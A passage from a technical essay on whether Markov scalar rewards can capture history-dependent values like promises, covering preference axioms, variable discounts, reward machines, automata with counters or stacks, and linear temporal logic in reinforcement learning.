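Some goals from earlier sections can't be represented by any scalar reward, Markov or not. For example, giving promises absolute priority over money violates continuity, because no extra sum can make up for even the smallest risk of a broken promise.

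The animal with a risk budget of 1% a day violates independence. It prefers foraging on half the days, which brings 5 units of food at a risk of 1%, to foraging every day, which exceeds the budget. Mixing each plan equally with staying at home reduces the first to 2.5 units at a risk of 0.5% and the second to 5 units at a risk of 1%. Both are now within the budget, so the animal prefers the second, even though both plans were mixed with the same alternative. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with abstract rewards.

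### From a utility to a sum of rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom they call memorylessness. It requires that the agent's ranking of any two futures from a state, or of any two gambles over futures, not depend on how the agent reached that state.

This is enough to break a utility into steps. Take a step $t$ and the futures $f$ that can follow it. By memorylessness, the person ranks these futures the same way whether or not $t$ comes first. Two utilities that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, so

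$$u(t \cdot f) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(f), \quad m(t) > 0.$$

Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1. Under a still stronger axiom, only the starting and final states matter. They think this last axiom suits chess and tennis but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete performs.

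Bowling and colleagues use one axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, that covers both discounted and plain sums. Let $A$ and $B$ be any two futures, or gambles over futures, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that step $t$ happens and then $A$. Each step has a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The axiom requires that

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

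where the fractions are probabilities and ∼ means that the person is indifferent.

For example, let $t$ be a dull hour on a train, with a reward of −1. Let $A$ be an evening with friends, worth 10, and $B$ an evening of television, worth 4. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, both probabilities are ½. One gamble gives her either the train and then her friends, or television straight away, and averages ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5. The other gives her either the train and then television, or her friends straight away, and averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 6.5. The chance of a train ride is the same in both, and she must be indifferent to which evening it delays, even though she much prefers the evening with friends.

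With $\gamma(t) = 0.9$, the train followed by friends is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the train followed by television is worth −1 + 3.6 = 2.6. At even odds, the gambles would be worth 6 and 6.3, so she would rather delay the television. The axiom corrects for this by making the delayed evening more likely than the immediate one, in a ratio of 10 to 9. Both gambles are then worth 11.6/1.9, or about 6.1.

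In terms of utility, the axiom says that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five of their axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ with $u(t \cdot f) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(f)$, where $t$ is a step and $f$ is the future that follows it. Because $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, a step can shrink the difference in utility between two futures but can't reverse it. Fixing $\gamma(t)$ at 1 makes the fifth axiom equivalent to additivity, and letting $\gamma(t)$ exceed 1 makes that axiom equivalent to memorylessness.

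Ranking policies requires a further assumption, because a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. A savings plan that leaves someone worse off for ten years but better off at every later date therefore ranks higher than the alternative. Abel and Ho describe this as a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one of several.

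### A discount that varies

The axioms allow γ to vary from step to step, though the textbook γ is constant. Steps may take different amounts of time, for instance. If the future should lose a tenth of its weight each year, a step that lasts a year needs a discount of 0.9 and a step that lasts a day needs about 0.9997. A discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode, so that the next round of golf doesn't affect the score for this one.

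Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of values that no constant discount fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with values of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and those four routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path is wrongly ranked above the low one. Every other constant discount below 1 also reverses their order. A discount that depends on the state and action fits all seven values.

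A constant discount is still enough if the agent will find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some Markov reward makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. The errors are in the values of inferior policies. These errors matter because agents in complex environments usually end up with an inferior policy, as Skalse and Abate stress.

Pitis even allows discount factors above 1, so a step can make the future count for more. Earlier economists had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, just as a chess player needn't evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening pawn move forever. The discount factors need only reduce the weight of future rewards in the long run.

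### The requirement that a promise breaks

Let $K$ be keeping the coin and $H$ handing it over. For the promise-keeper, keeping is worse than handing over by 3 after a loan, and better by 1 after a gift. The fifth axiom would require

$$-3 = \gamma(\text{loan})\,[u(K) - u(H)], \qquad 1 = \gamma(\text{gift})\,[u(K) - u(H)].$$

The expression in brackets is the same in both equations. If it is positive, the discount for the loan must be negative. If it is negative, the discount for the gift must be negative, and if it is zero, neither equation holds. The axiom reasonably rules out negative discounts. An agent with a negative discount for borrowing would reverse all its later preferences after taking out a loan, and would then prefer toothache to health.

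If the ranking of two futures from the same state reverses with the past, no Markov reward on that state can fit both rankings, whatever the discounts are. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can't capture a task like the garden with one bed of each flower for the same reason, since planting tulips at the back is better if roses were planted in front and worse if tulips were.

Variable discounts can't change how much one outcome matters without also rescaling everything else that follows. Suppose breaking a solemn oath is worth −4 and breaking a casual promise is worth −2. A designer can get these values from a single penalty of 4 by giving the oath a discount of 1 and the casual promise a discount of 0.5. But the discount of 0.5 also halves any gain from breaking the promise. If the agent can gain 3 by breaking its word, the total is −4 + 3 = −1 after the oath and −2 + 1.5 =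 −0.5 after the casual promise, so the agent keeps both. Most people would break the casual promise if the gain were still worth the full 3 to them, because −2 + 3 = 1. Whether they prefer to keep or break their word depends on which promise they made, and no positive discount can reproduce that reversal.

### Is the preference, the state or the axiom at fault?

It is hard to show that the promise-keeper is irrational. She has no cyclical preferences to exploit. Before she receives the coin, she plans to repay it if it is a loan and keep it if it is a gift, and afterwards she still wants to. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a theory of such preferences. His consistency axiom lets preferences depend on the past, as long as the person agrees in advance with what she will want after each history. The promise-keeper therefore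 doesn't need to be resolute in McClennen's sense, because she never comes to prefer abandoning her plan.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness on different grounds. They find it reasonable to assume that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it also contains everything needed to compare futures. But a state that is enough to predict what happens next may leave out something that matters for judging it, as with the golf ball nudged by a foot.

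The state is more likely to be the problem. Pitis shows how to fix it by grouping histories that end in the same original state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. Each group becomes a new state. The coin example has two groups, loans and gifts. Haskell's version also requires the histories in a group to be equally good under every shared plan, and to stay equivalent after any further step they share. He proves that, for problems with a fixed end, this grouping gives the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate plans step by step.

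Such a memory can be far smaller than the full record. If someone may borrow a coin on each of twenty days, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns of borrowing, but 21 states are enough if all that matters is how many coins she still owes. But Pitis warns that the number of states needed can be infinite even when there are few original states.

Bowling and colleagues also let the reward depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. For example, a lender who keeps a ledger can penalise the agent for keeping a borrowed coin, and that reward is Markov with respect to the ledger. The agent still needs its own memory to know which coins to return.

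A rich enough state makes any history-dependent preference pass the test. If the state is the entire history, each state has only one possible past, so no ranking can reverse with the past. But we then learn nothing about human values from the claim that Markov reward is enough. The claim is informative only if we fix the state description first, and it is false if that description is "at home with a coin".

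Pitis also questions the axioms' starting point, doubting that people can rank bare histories consistently, because they often consider what might have happened. The two coastal hikers took the same steps, but only one could have turned back. Pitis therefore ranks prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy for everything that might follow. Prospects account for risks that never materialised, but ranking them requires comparisons that nobody makes in practice, since an agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state. Pitis therefore has to imagine a designer choosing the agent's starting state from behind a veil of ignorance.

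For promises, changing the state seems to me the most sensible of these answers, because it does not change the value and requires only information that the promise-keeper already uses.

### Two people with different patience

A reward may have to depend on the past even if nobody's values do. In the earlier example, a robot can each day do either a job worth 1 to Ben or a job worth 0.5 to Carla. Ben's discount factor is 0.5 a day and Carla's is 0.9. Each has a Markov reward, and the robot maximises the sum of their returns.

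| What the robot does | Ben | Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works for Carla | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One day for Ben, then Carla | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Two days for Ben, then Carla | 1.5 | 4.05 | 5.55 |
| Three days for Ben, then Carla | 1.75 | 3.65 | 5.40 |
| Always works for Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 |

As before, the best plan is to work for Ben for two days and then switch. But if the robot repeats the calculation every morning with equal weights, it gets the same table each time and always decides to start with two days for Ben. It never reaches Carla's jobs, so it gets the outcome in the last row. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes the same problem for one agent who values both work and play. Each day the agent would most like to play today and work from tomorrow on, so it never works.

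Pitis proves that no other way of combining the rewards avoids this under the following assumptions. Ben, Carla and the robot each satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the robot's preferences today about tomorrow match its preferences tomorrow. The robot is indifferent whenever both people are, the method works for any pair of preferences, and both people's preferences count.

Harsanyi's theorem then makes the robot's utility a weighted sum with fixed weights $w_1$ for Ben and $w_2$ for Carla. Today, the robot gives Ben's welfare from tomorrow onwards a weight of $w_1\gamma_1$ and Carla's a weight of $w_2\gamma_2$. Tomorrow it will use $w_1$ and $w_2$ again. For the two rankings to agree, the robot needs a discount $\gamma$ of its own with

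$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma, \qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma,$$

which is possible only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, it isn't.

Pitis lets the weights depend on the history by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount after every step. If both weights start at 1, then by the third day Ben's is 0.25 and Carla's is 0.81, which is enough for the robot to switch as planned. This adds only one number per person to the state. With constant discounts, these numbers depend only on how many days have passed, so the robot could just count days. This is a much weaker kind of history dependence than a promise involves, since no particular past event matters. If the discounts depend on states and actions, though, the weights depend on what happened.

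Ben may not like this solution. By the eleventh day his weight has fallen to about 0.001, while Carla's is still about 0.35, and the robot will never work for him again because he was impatient on the first morning. Yet he may be just as keen to have his job done on the eleventh. Pitis recognises that this gives the first day's preferences control over all later ones and proposes two compromises. The robot can reset the weights periodically. If it did so every thirty days, Ben would get two days in each thirty. Or it can let the weights drift back towards their starting values. Both compromises give up some consistency over time to treat later days more fairly. The robot could instead apply one discount to both people, which makes ordinary Markov reward sufficient again but overrides what at least one of them thinks about waiting.

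### Is one number too few?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. This claim is about how abilities arise, whereas Sutton's older hypothesis is about what goals are. But they also say that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues dispute the restriction to one number.

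A single numerical reward can capture a promise to repay a loan if it is allowed to depend on the loan. Separate rewards for money and honesty can't distinguish a loan from a gift if both depend only on being at home with a coin and on what the agent does with it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves a general result without assuming continuity, but keeps memorylessness. The resulting rewards are lists of numbers, compared in order of priority, with matrices as multipliers. Such a reward can put honesty absolutely above money, but it still can't make the right act depend on where the coin came from.

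Silver and colleagues' claim about trade-offs over time needs a similar qualification. One number per step can represent Ben's patience or Carla's, but it also has to depend on the date to represent a consistent compromise between them.

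## Does it help to put the past into the state?

The compromise between Ben and Carla becomes a Markov reward if the robot's state includes the date. One extra bit in the state is enough for the coin, and including the whole history would be enough for any reward. A defender of Markov reward can therefore say that promises cause problems only when the designer leaves them out of the state.

That is correct, but the agent still has to learn what to do in the larger state space. With ten possible combinations of state and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and a million training runs cover at most one in a hundred trillion of them. No history recurs within a run, because each step makes it longer. A golfer who lands in the same bunker again can use what she learnt there last time. If her state were the whole history, she would have to learn the bunker shot separately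 after a good drive and after a bad one.

This matters for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. Q-learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if the agent tries every action in every state again and again. A neural network can replace the table by treating similar histories alike, but it is not guaranteed to learn the right similarities, as with the network that failed to learn a combination lock from a list of its past actions.

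### Keeping only the relevant past

Planning researchers had already added memory by hand for simple requests, and in 1996 Bacchus and colleagues set out to automate this. In their method, the designer writes formulas about the past and assigns a number to each. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. Because the formulas never refer to the future, the reward at each step doesn't depend on later events.

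The wording of a formula needs care. A reward for "coffee now, and a request at some time before" would pay the robot for a hundred coffees after a single request. To pay only for the first, the designer can write

$$\text{coffee} \wedge \text{previously}(\text{no coffee since request}).$$

She can also reward promptness by adding up the rewards for several formulas. If "within one step of the request", "within two steps" and "within three steps" each carry a reward of 1, then coffee earns 3 after one step, 2 after two steps and 1 after three steps.

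The algorithm finds what the robot must remember by working backwards from each formula to what had to be true one step earlier. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that is due if Q holds now and P held two steps ago. Let Q be pouring tea and P adding the leaves, with one step per minute. At any minute the robot may be pouring, adding leaves, both or neither, which gives four basic states. It always has to know whether it added leaves one minute ago, because that may decide the next reward. It needs to know whether it added them two minutes ago only if it is pouring now. The two states without pouring therefore split into two each and the two with pouring into four each, for a total of 12 states. Storing ten minutes of complete history would take 4¹⁰ states, or about a million.

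How much this saves depends on the formula. To reward tea that has brewed for *n* minutes, the robot must remember in which of the last *n* minutes it added leaves, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. With *n* = 20, that is about a million again, and no algorithm could avoid it. Finding the smallest sufficient memory can also take a long time. Bacchus and colleagues give a quick way to choose the labels, which may make distinctions that don't affect the reward, and a slower one that avoids them but can take exponentially many steps.

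### Reward machines

Their algorithm assumes that the designer knows the probabilities of moving between states. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover those for itself, but it needn't discover the reward in the same way, because somebody wrote it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may as well see how the reward works. They introduced the reward machine for this purpose. In the simple form that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define in a longer paper, *Reward Machines*, it consists of

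$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle.$$

Here $U$ is a finite set of memory states, $u_0$ is the initial memory state, and $F$ is a set of final states, which is empty if the task never ends. A separate labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ lists the events that occur as the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. If the machine is in memory state $u$ and the events $\sigma$ occur, it outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to memory state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$.

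For the coin example, the events are "loan", "gift", "keep" and "hand over".

| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin yet | Loan | 0 | Borrowed coin |
| No coin yet | Gift | 0 | Own coin |
| Borrowed coin | Keep | −3 | End |
| Borrowed coin | Hand over | 0 | End |
| Own coin | Keep | 1 | End |
| Own coin | Hand over | 0 | End |

The agent then acts on pairs $(s, u)$ of an environment state and a memory state. These pairs form the product of the environment and the machine, which is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the environment has the states "being lent a coin", "being given a coin" and "at home with a coin", there are nine pairs before the end, but only four can occur. In two of them the agent is at home, in one with a borrowed coin and in the other with its own, so a stationary policy can now repay the loans and keep the gifts. If the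 agent spends twenty steps shopping before it decides, the machine needs no more memory, whereas a complete history would include every shop.

In the general form of a reward machine, each memory state has its own reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ instead of one number per event. A designer can then penalize a robot for the force it puts into its joints while also rewarding it for finishing a lap. With a single memory state, a reward machine can express any Markov reward. With more, it can distinguish any histories that a finite list of regular expressions can. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, such as "a loan, then anything except a repayment, then a purchase". Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) propose in *LTL and Beyond* that designers write rewards in any formal language they like and translate them into reward machines for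 learning.

### Learning from what would have happened

Any standard algorithm can learn on the product, but it treats "at home with a borrowed coin" and "at home with one's own coin" as unrelated. Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that the agent can use the machine to learn about both at once. Suppose it borrows a coin and keeps it, and the machine gives out −3. The table above shows that the same step would have earned 1 if the coin had been a gift. The agent can therefore update its estimate for every memory state $u$ after each step, using

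$$q(s, u, a) \leftarrow q(s, u, a) + \alpha \left[ r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a') - q(s, u, a) \right],$$

where $r_u$ and $u'$ are the reward and next memory state that the machine would have produced from $u$, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. When the task ends, the term with γ drops out. If all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5, keeping one borrowed coin lowers the estimate for keeping loans to −1.5 and raises the estimate for keeping gifts to 0.5. The agent has learnt something about gifts without receiving one.

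This works because the memory state affects the reward but not what happens next in the environment. If lenders come to collect when somebody keeps their coins, the loan changes what happens next, and the environment state has to include it. If the state is correct, the method keeps Q-learning's guarantee of eventually finding an optimal policy.

The 2018 paper tested the idea of keeping one table of estimates per memory state in a small grid office. The four tasks included fetching coffee, delivering mail and patrolling four points, all without stepping on the decorations. Across 30 trials, the agent using separate tables quickly learnt optimal policies for all four tasks, while ordinary Q-learning on the product had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 training steps. An agent that walks into the office without coffee has failed at its present task, but it has learnt a route it will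 need once it has coffee.

The largest differences appeared in harder environments. In one, a simulated robot with six joints, loosely modelled on a cheetah, received a reward of 1,000 for each lap it completed between two points. With experience reuse, it averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried learning a separate policy for each move between memory states, which produced about 6 laps. Under those policies, the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, because no policy accounted for the turn that followed. An ordinary algorithm on the product was no better than random after 30 million steps and over three days of training.

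Experience reuse doesn't help on every task. When the robot had to pass five points in order and earned the reward of 1,000 only at the last one, it finished in under 90 steps with the separate policies. With experience reuse it sometimes finished in 120 steps, but not reliably, because imagining other memory states seldom revealed a reward.

Reuse also takes more computation per step, because the agent updates its estimates for every memory state of every task. Average running times were as follows.

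| Test | Ordinary learning on the product | Reusing each experience | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Cheetah laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

For a robot in a real office, where every step takes time and may break something, taking fewer steps is usually worth the extra computing, but this is less clear in a fast simulator.

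The machine can also supply hints in the form of extra rewards. Let Φ be any function of the environment state and the memory state. Adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the discounted additions cancel along any history except for a constant at the start. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.09 for each step before it has coffee and 0.1 for each step afterwards. It also receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration at the start, but this gives it no advantage, because standing still for ever yields the same discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. These hints sped up Q-learning in the grids but didn't help in the continuous environments.

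### Twenty lenders and uncounted coins

An agent that only has to count the coins it owes needs few memory states. If it borrows from twenty different people and must repay the right ones, it needs 2²⁰, or about a million, one for each possible set of creditors. No machine can merge any of these states, because any two sets differ by at least one person, and handing that person a coin repays a debt in one case but not in the other. With thirty lenders there are over a billion memory states, and an agent that updates all of them after each step would spend nearly all its time updating. The 2018 paper suggests updating a random selection when there are too many.

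A designer can write one small machine per lender, with the two memory states "owes" and "doesn't owe", and add up their rewards instead of writing out a million states. If the debts don't affect each other, the agent can learn about each separately. The roofer's six promises do affect each other, because he can't be on two roofs at once. Which roof he should finish today depends on which others he still owes, so he has to consider all 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

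No reward machine can count without limit. Suppose a machine has 100 memory states and the agent may borrow any number of coins. There are 101 possible debts from 0 to 100 coins, so at least two of them must share a memory state. If those are 40 and 73, the machine can't distinguish the two borrowers from then on. It must give both the same reward for stopping after 40 repayments, even though only the one who owed 40 has repaid in full.

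Some counting doesn't need memory, because the return is already a sum of rewards, just as a golf score is a sum of strokes. Without discounting, a reward of −1 for each coin borrowed and 1 for each coin handed back totals zero when the agent has repaid everything. But the agent could then get a positive total by handing back more coins than it borrowed. To stop giving rewards once the debt is repaid, the machine would have to track the balance. A finite machine can do this for any debt up to a fixed maximum, and in practice many debts have such a limit.

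### Counters, stacks and stored numbers

Several researchers have added memory without a fixed limit. Counting reward automata have counters that go up and down. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine can read only the top one. With one lender, the machine can add a symbol for each coin borrowed and remove one for each coin repaid, so an empty stack means the debt is clear. Because a stack also preserves order, the machine can reward a walker for closing a row of gates in the reverse of the order in which she opened them. A stack is less suited to two lenders whose coins can be repaid in any order, because the symbol to remove may not be on top.

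Two counters would handle both lenders, but they would also make the machine powerful enough to carry out any computation. The designer would then have no general method for determining whether a given machine will ever give out a reward.

In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) use a language that engineers developed for checking software while it runs. The language can store a number under a name and refer to it later, so it suits a promise such as "I'll pay back whatever you lend me". They tested it on a grid of letters. Square A showed a number *N* between 1 and 10, and the agent then had to visit B, then C, then D *N* times. For *N* up to 3, the new method learnt faster than counting automata with ordinary Q-learning, but slower than counting automata that reused each experience. Above 3, the counting automata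 failed.

They failed because the researchers had written them only for values up to 3, a limit that the paper calls arbitrary. An ordinary reward machine with about thirty memory states could also express this task for *N* up to 10. Stored numbers help here because the designer writes the rule once instead of once per number. Donnelly and colleagues make the same point with a task in which the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than *M* times, and to D otherwise. Ordinary machines and counting automata need about *M* branches, while the researchers' own specification stays the same length as *M* grows.

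They also compared agents that could see the specification's memory with agents that received rewards from the same specification but couldn't see its memory. With *N* fixed at 1, the agents that could see it learnt the task within 1,000 attempts, and the others never learnt it reliably. The reward looked random to the others because moving to C was right if they had already visited A and B and wrong if they hadn't. The agent in the coin example that doesn't remember where the coin came from has the same problem.

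With unlimited memory, the set of memory states can be infinite, and tabular Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues used only tasks that needed a finite number of memory states.

### When the events are uncertain

All these machines depend on the events they receive. Suppose a detector mistakes loans for gifts, and gifts for loans, with probability *e*. Whenever it mistakes a loan for a gift, the machine moves to "own coin" and gives a reward of 1 if the agent keeps the coin. The agent has broken a promise but cannot learn this, because the reward is exactly what an honest agent would get. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and concede that this is unrealistic for many real problems. They write that even if the designer knows how often a detector fails, it is unclear which memory state should come next.

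One answer is to remember how likely each possibility is. Loans and gifts are equally common, so a coin that the detector calls a gift is really a loan with probability *e*. If the agent has to answer for the actual promise, keeping that coin is worth

$$(1 - e) \times 1 + e \times (-3) = 1 - 4e,$$

which is better than handing it over only if *e* is below 1/4. With errors 10% of the time, keeping the coin is worth 0.6, and the agent breaks its promise on one loan in ten. If it can consult the detector repeatedly, and each reading errs independently, it has to remember by how many the readings of "gift" outnumber the readings of "loan". That is another count without a fixed limit.

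One extension, in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), allows the next memory state to be random. Such a machine could represent a lender who, when asked, forgives one debt in ten. But the machine still receives the correct events.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (short version 2022, full version 2025) deals with noisy rewards. In its main example, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market where prices fluctuate. If the agent knows the machine, it can learn as before, because only the average price affects which policy is best. But if it has to infer the machine from its rewards, an algorithm that expects exact rewards may take each new price as evidence of a different history and keep adding memory states to explain it.

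The paper's algorithm accepts any reward within a known distance of the expected one. It works only if noise doesn't hide the difference between two rewards. For example, it couldn't distinguish a reward that varied between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varied between 0 and 1, even if their averages were 0.15 and 0.5. In two case studies, the algorithm did better than methods that ignore noise and a method that tries to average it out.

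An agent that can't observe the full state may need memory even to work out what state it is in. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use machines whose events come from the agent's observations. Following earlier work by Toro Icarte and colleagues, they call such a machine perfect if its memory state, together with the latest observation and action, predicts the next observation and the reward as well as the whole history does. By this standard, a machine that records one unreliable reading of "loan" or "gift" can be perfect even if the reading is wrong, as long as the agent never gets any other information.

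Malegaonkar and colleagues trained neural networks to form their own memory instead of giving their agents a machine. In one test, the agent had to follow an invisible path, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. The path stayed the same throughout an attempt, so an agent that remembered its mistakes could get further each time. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the end, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts after 20 million steps. With an extra reward of 0.1 for each step of progress, their success rates were 26% to 75%. A network without memory succeeded in about 5% of attempts with either reward.

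More frequent rewards weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers rewarded the networks just as often for returning to familiar squares, success fell to between 2% and 7%. A bonus for visiting new places, without any reward for progress, raised success above 50% in two of the five networks but barely helped two others. These results come from a maze, where the designer knows the path and can reward each correct step. An agent that must remember a loan for months may need something similar, such as a small reward for correctly naming the lender long before repayment is due.

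## What can temporal logic say, and can an agent learn from it?

The designer of a reward machine has to choose its memory states and the size of every reward. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer instead writes a condition that the whole history should meet, and software works out what the agent has to remember. Engineers have used LTL since Amir Pnueli's work in 1977 to state what a program must do, such as that a lift must never move with its doors open.

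An LTL formula starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent makes a promise". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and adds four operators:

- "Next A" means that A is true one step later.
- "Always A" means that A is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually A" means that A is true now or at some later step.
- "A until B" means that B becomes true at some point and A is true at every step before that.

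The table gives formulas for several values. In the last two rows, the agent makes a single promise at the start.

| Value | Formula | Can a finite history show failure? | Can a finite history show success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never violate a right | always (not violation) | Yes | No |
| Keep every promise eventually | always (promise → eventually kept) | No | No |
| Keep every promise within two steps | always (promise → (kept or next kept or next next kept)) | Yes | No |
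| Keep one promise eventually | eventually kept | No | Yes |
| Keep one promise within two steps | kept or next kept or next next kept | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Ben promised to return a book *eventually* and still has it ten years later. He hasn't broken his promise, because he could return the book tomorrow, and the same will be true after fifty years. So no finite history can show that he broke a promise with no deadline. If the promise has a deadline, a finite history can show that he missed it, and this is closer to what people usually mean by a promise.

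If the agent promises a coin to Ben on Monday and another to Carla on Tuesday, paying Carla on Wednesday makes "kept" true and satisfies the formula for both promises. The designer therefore needs separate statements for each person. All the formulas about "every promise" are also true of an agent that never promises anything. Because a formula is true or false of a single history, LTL can't distinguish the two coastal hikers who took the same steps when only one could have turned back.

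### From a formula to an automaton

Software can turn any LTL formula into an automaton that follows events step by step. For "keep every promise eventually", the two memory states "nothing owed" and "something owed" are enough. A history satisfies the formula if the automaton is in "nothing owed" infinitely often.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once:

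$$(\text{not petrol}) \text{ until } (\text{petrol and next always not petrol}).$$

Its automaton has three memory states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. The car satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches "one visit" and stays there.

As with a reward machine, the agent then chooses actions based on a pair of an environment state and a memory state. If there are finitely many pairs, the agent will, with probability 1, end up in a set of pairs that it never leaves. In some of these sets it satisfies the formula, for example by driving around away from the station after visiting it once. To maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, the agent has to maximise its chance of ending up in such a set. If it knows the transition probabilities, standard algorithms can compute the best policy.

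The designer no longer has to choose the size of a penalty, which can be impossible to get right. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to a street. A robot should get home without entering a neighbour's garden. It can cut across the garden, which takes one step, or use an icy pavement, where it may slide into the garden with probability *p* and get stuck there for ever. Under the formula "(not in garden) until home", the pavement is the better route whenever *p* is below 1, because cutting across always fails.

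Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for getting home and −*r* for each step in the garden, with γ = 0.8. Cutting across is worth 0.8 − *r*. The pavement is worth 0.8(1 − *p*) − 5*pr*, since getting stuck for ever brings a total penalty of *r*/(1 − 0.8) = 5*r*. With *p* = 0.1, the pavement is better whenever *r* is above 0.16. With *p* = 0.3, it is never better, because the expected penalty from sliding is 1.5*r* and the penalty for cutting across is only *r*. One bit of memory, recording whether the robot has ever been in the garden, solves the problem because the designer can then reward the robot for getting home only if it hasn't.

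### Waiting or posting

Memory doesn't resolve every conflict between LTL and discounted reward. Suppose an agent owes a coin to a lender who comes to a café each day with probability *p*. It can wait for her there or post the coin, which reaches her the same day with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets lost. For any *p* above 0, an agent that keeps waiting will eventually repay her with probability 1, so waiting is more likely than posting to satisfy the formula "eventually repaid".

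Now give the agent a reward of 1 for repaying, discounted by γ for each day of delay. Posting is worth 0.9, and waiting is worth

$$V = p + (1-p)\gamma V = \frac{p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.92 if *p* = 0.1 but only 0.09 if *p* = 0.001. The agent waits if *p* is above about 0.083 and posts the coin otherwise. To make it wait when *p* = 0.001, the designer must raise γ above 0.99988. For any γ below 1, the agent still posts the coin if *p* is small enough, so a designer who doesn't know *p* can't know which γ is high enough.

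Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later violations, as it did for the roofer. With γ = 0.99, the agent would rather be certain to violate a right 300 days from now than accept a 10% chance of violating one today, even though only the second option could satisfy "never violate a right".

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no choice of discounted reward avoids this. Even when the aim is just to reach a goal, they give a set of states and actions for which every such reward leads to the wrong policy under some transition probabilities. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. It assumes that the designer has to choose the reward before knowing the transition probabilities, as is usually the case in reinforcement learning.

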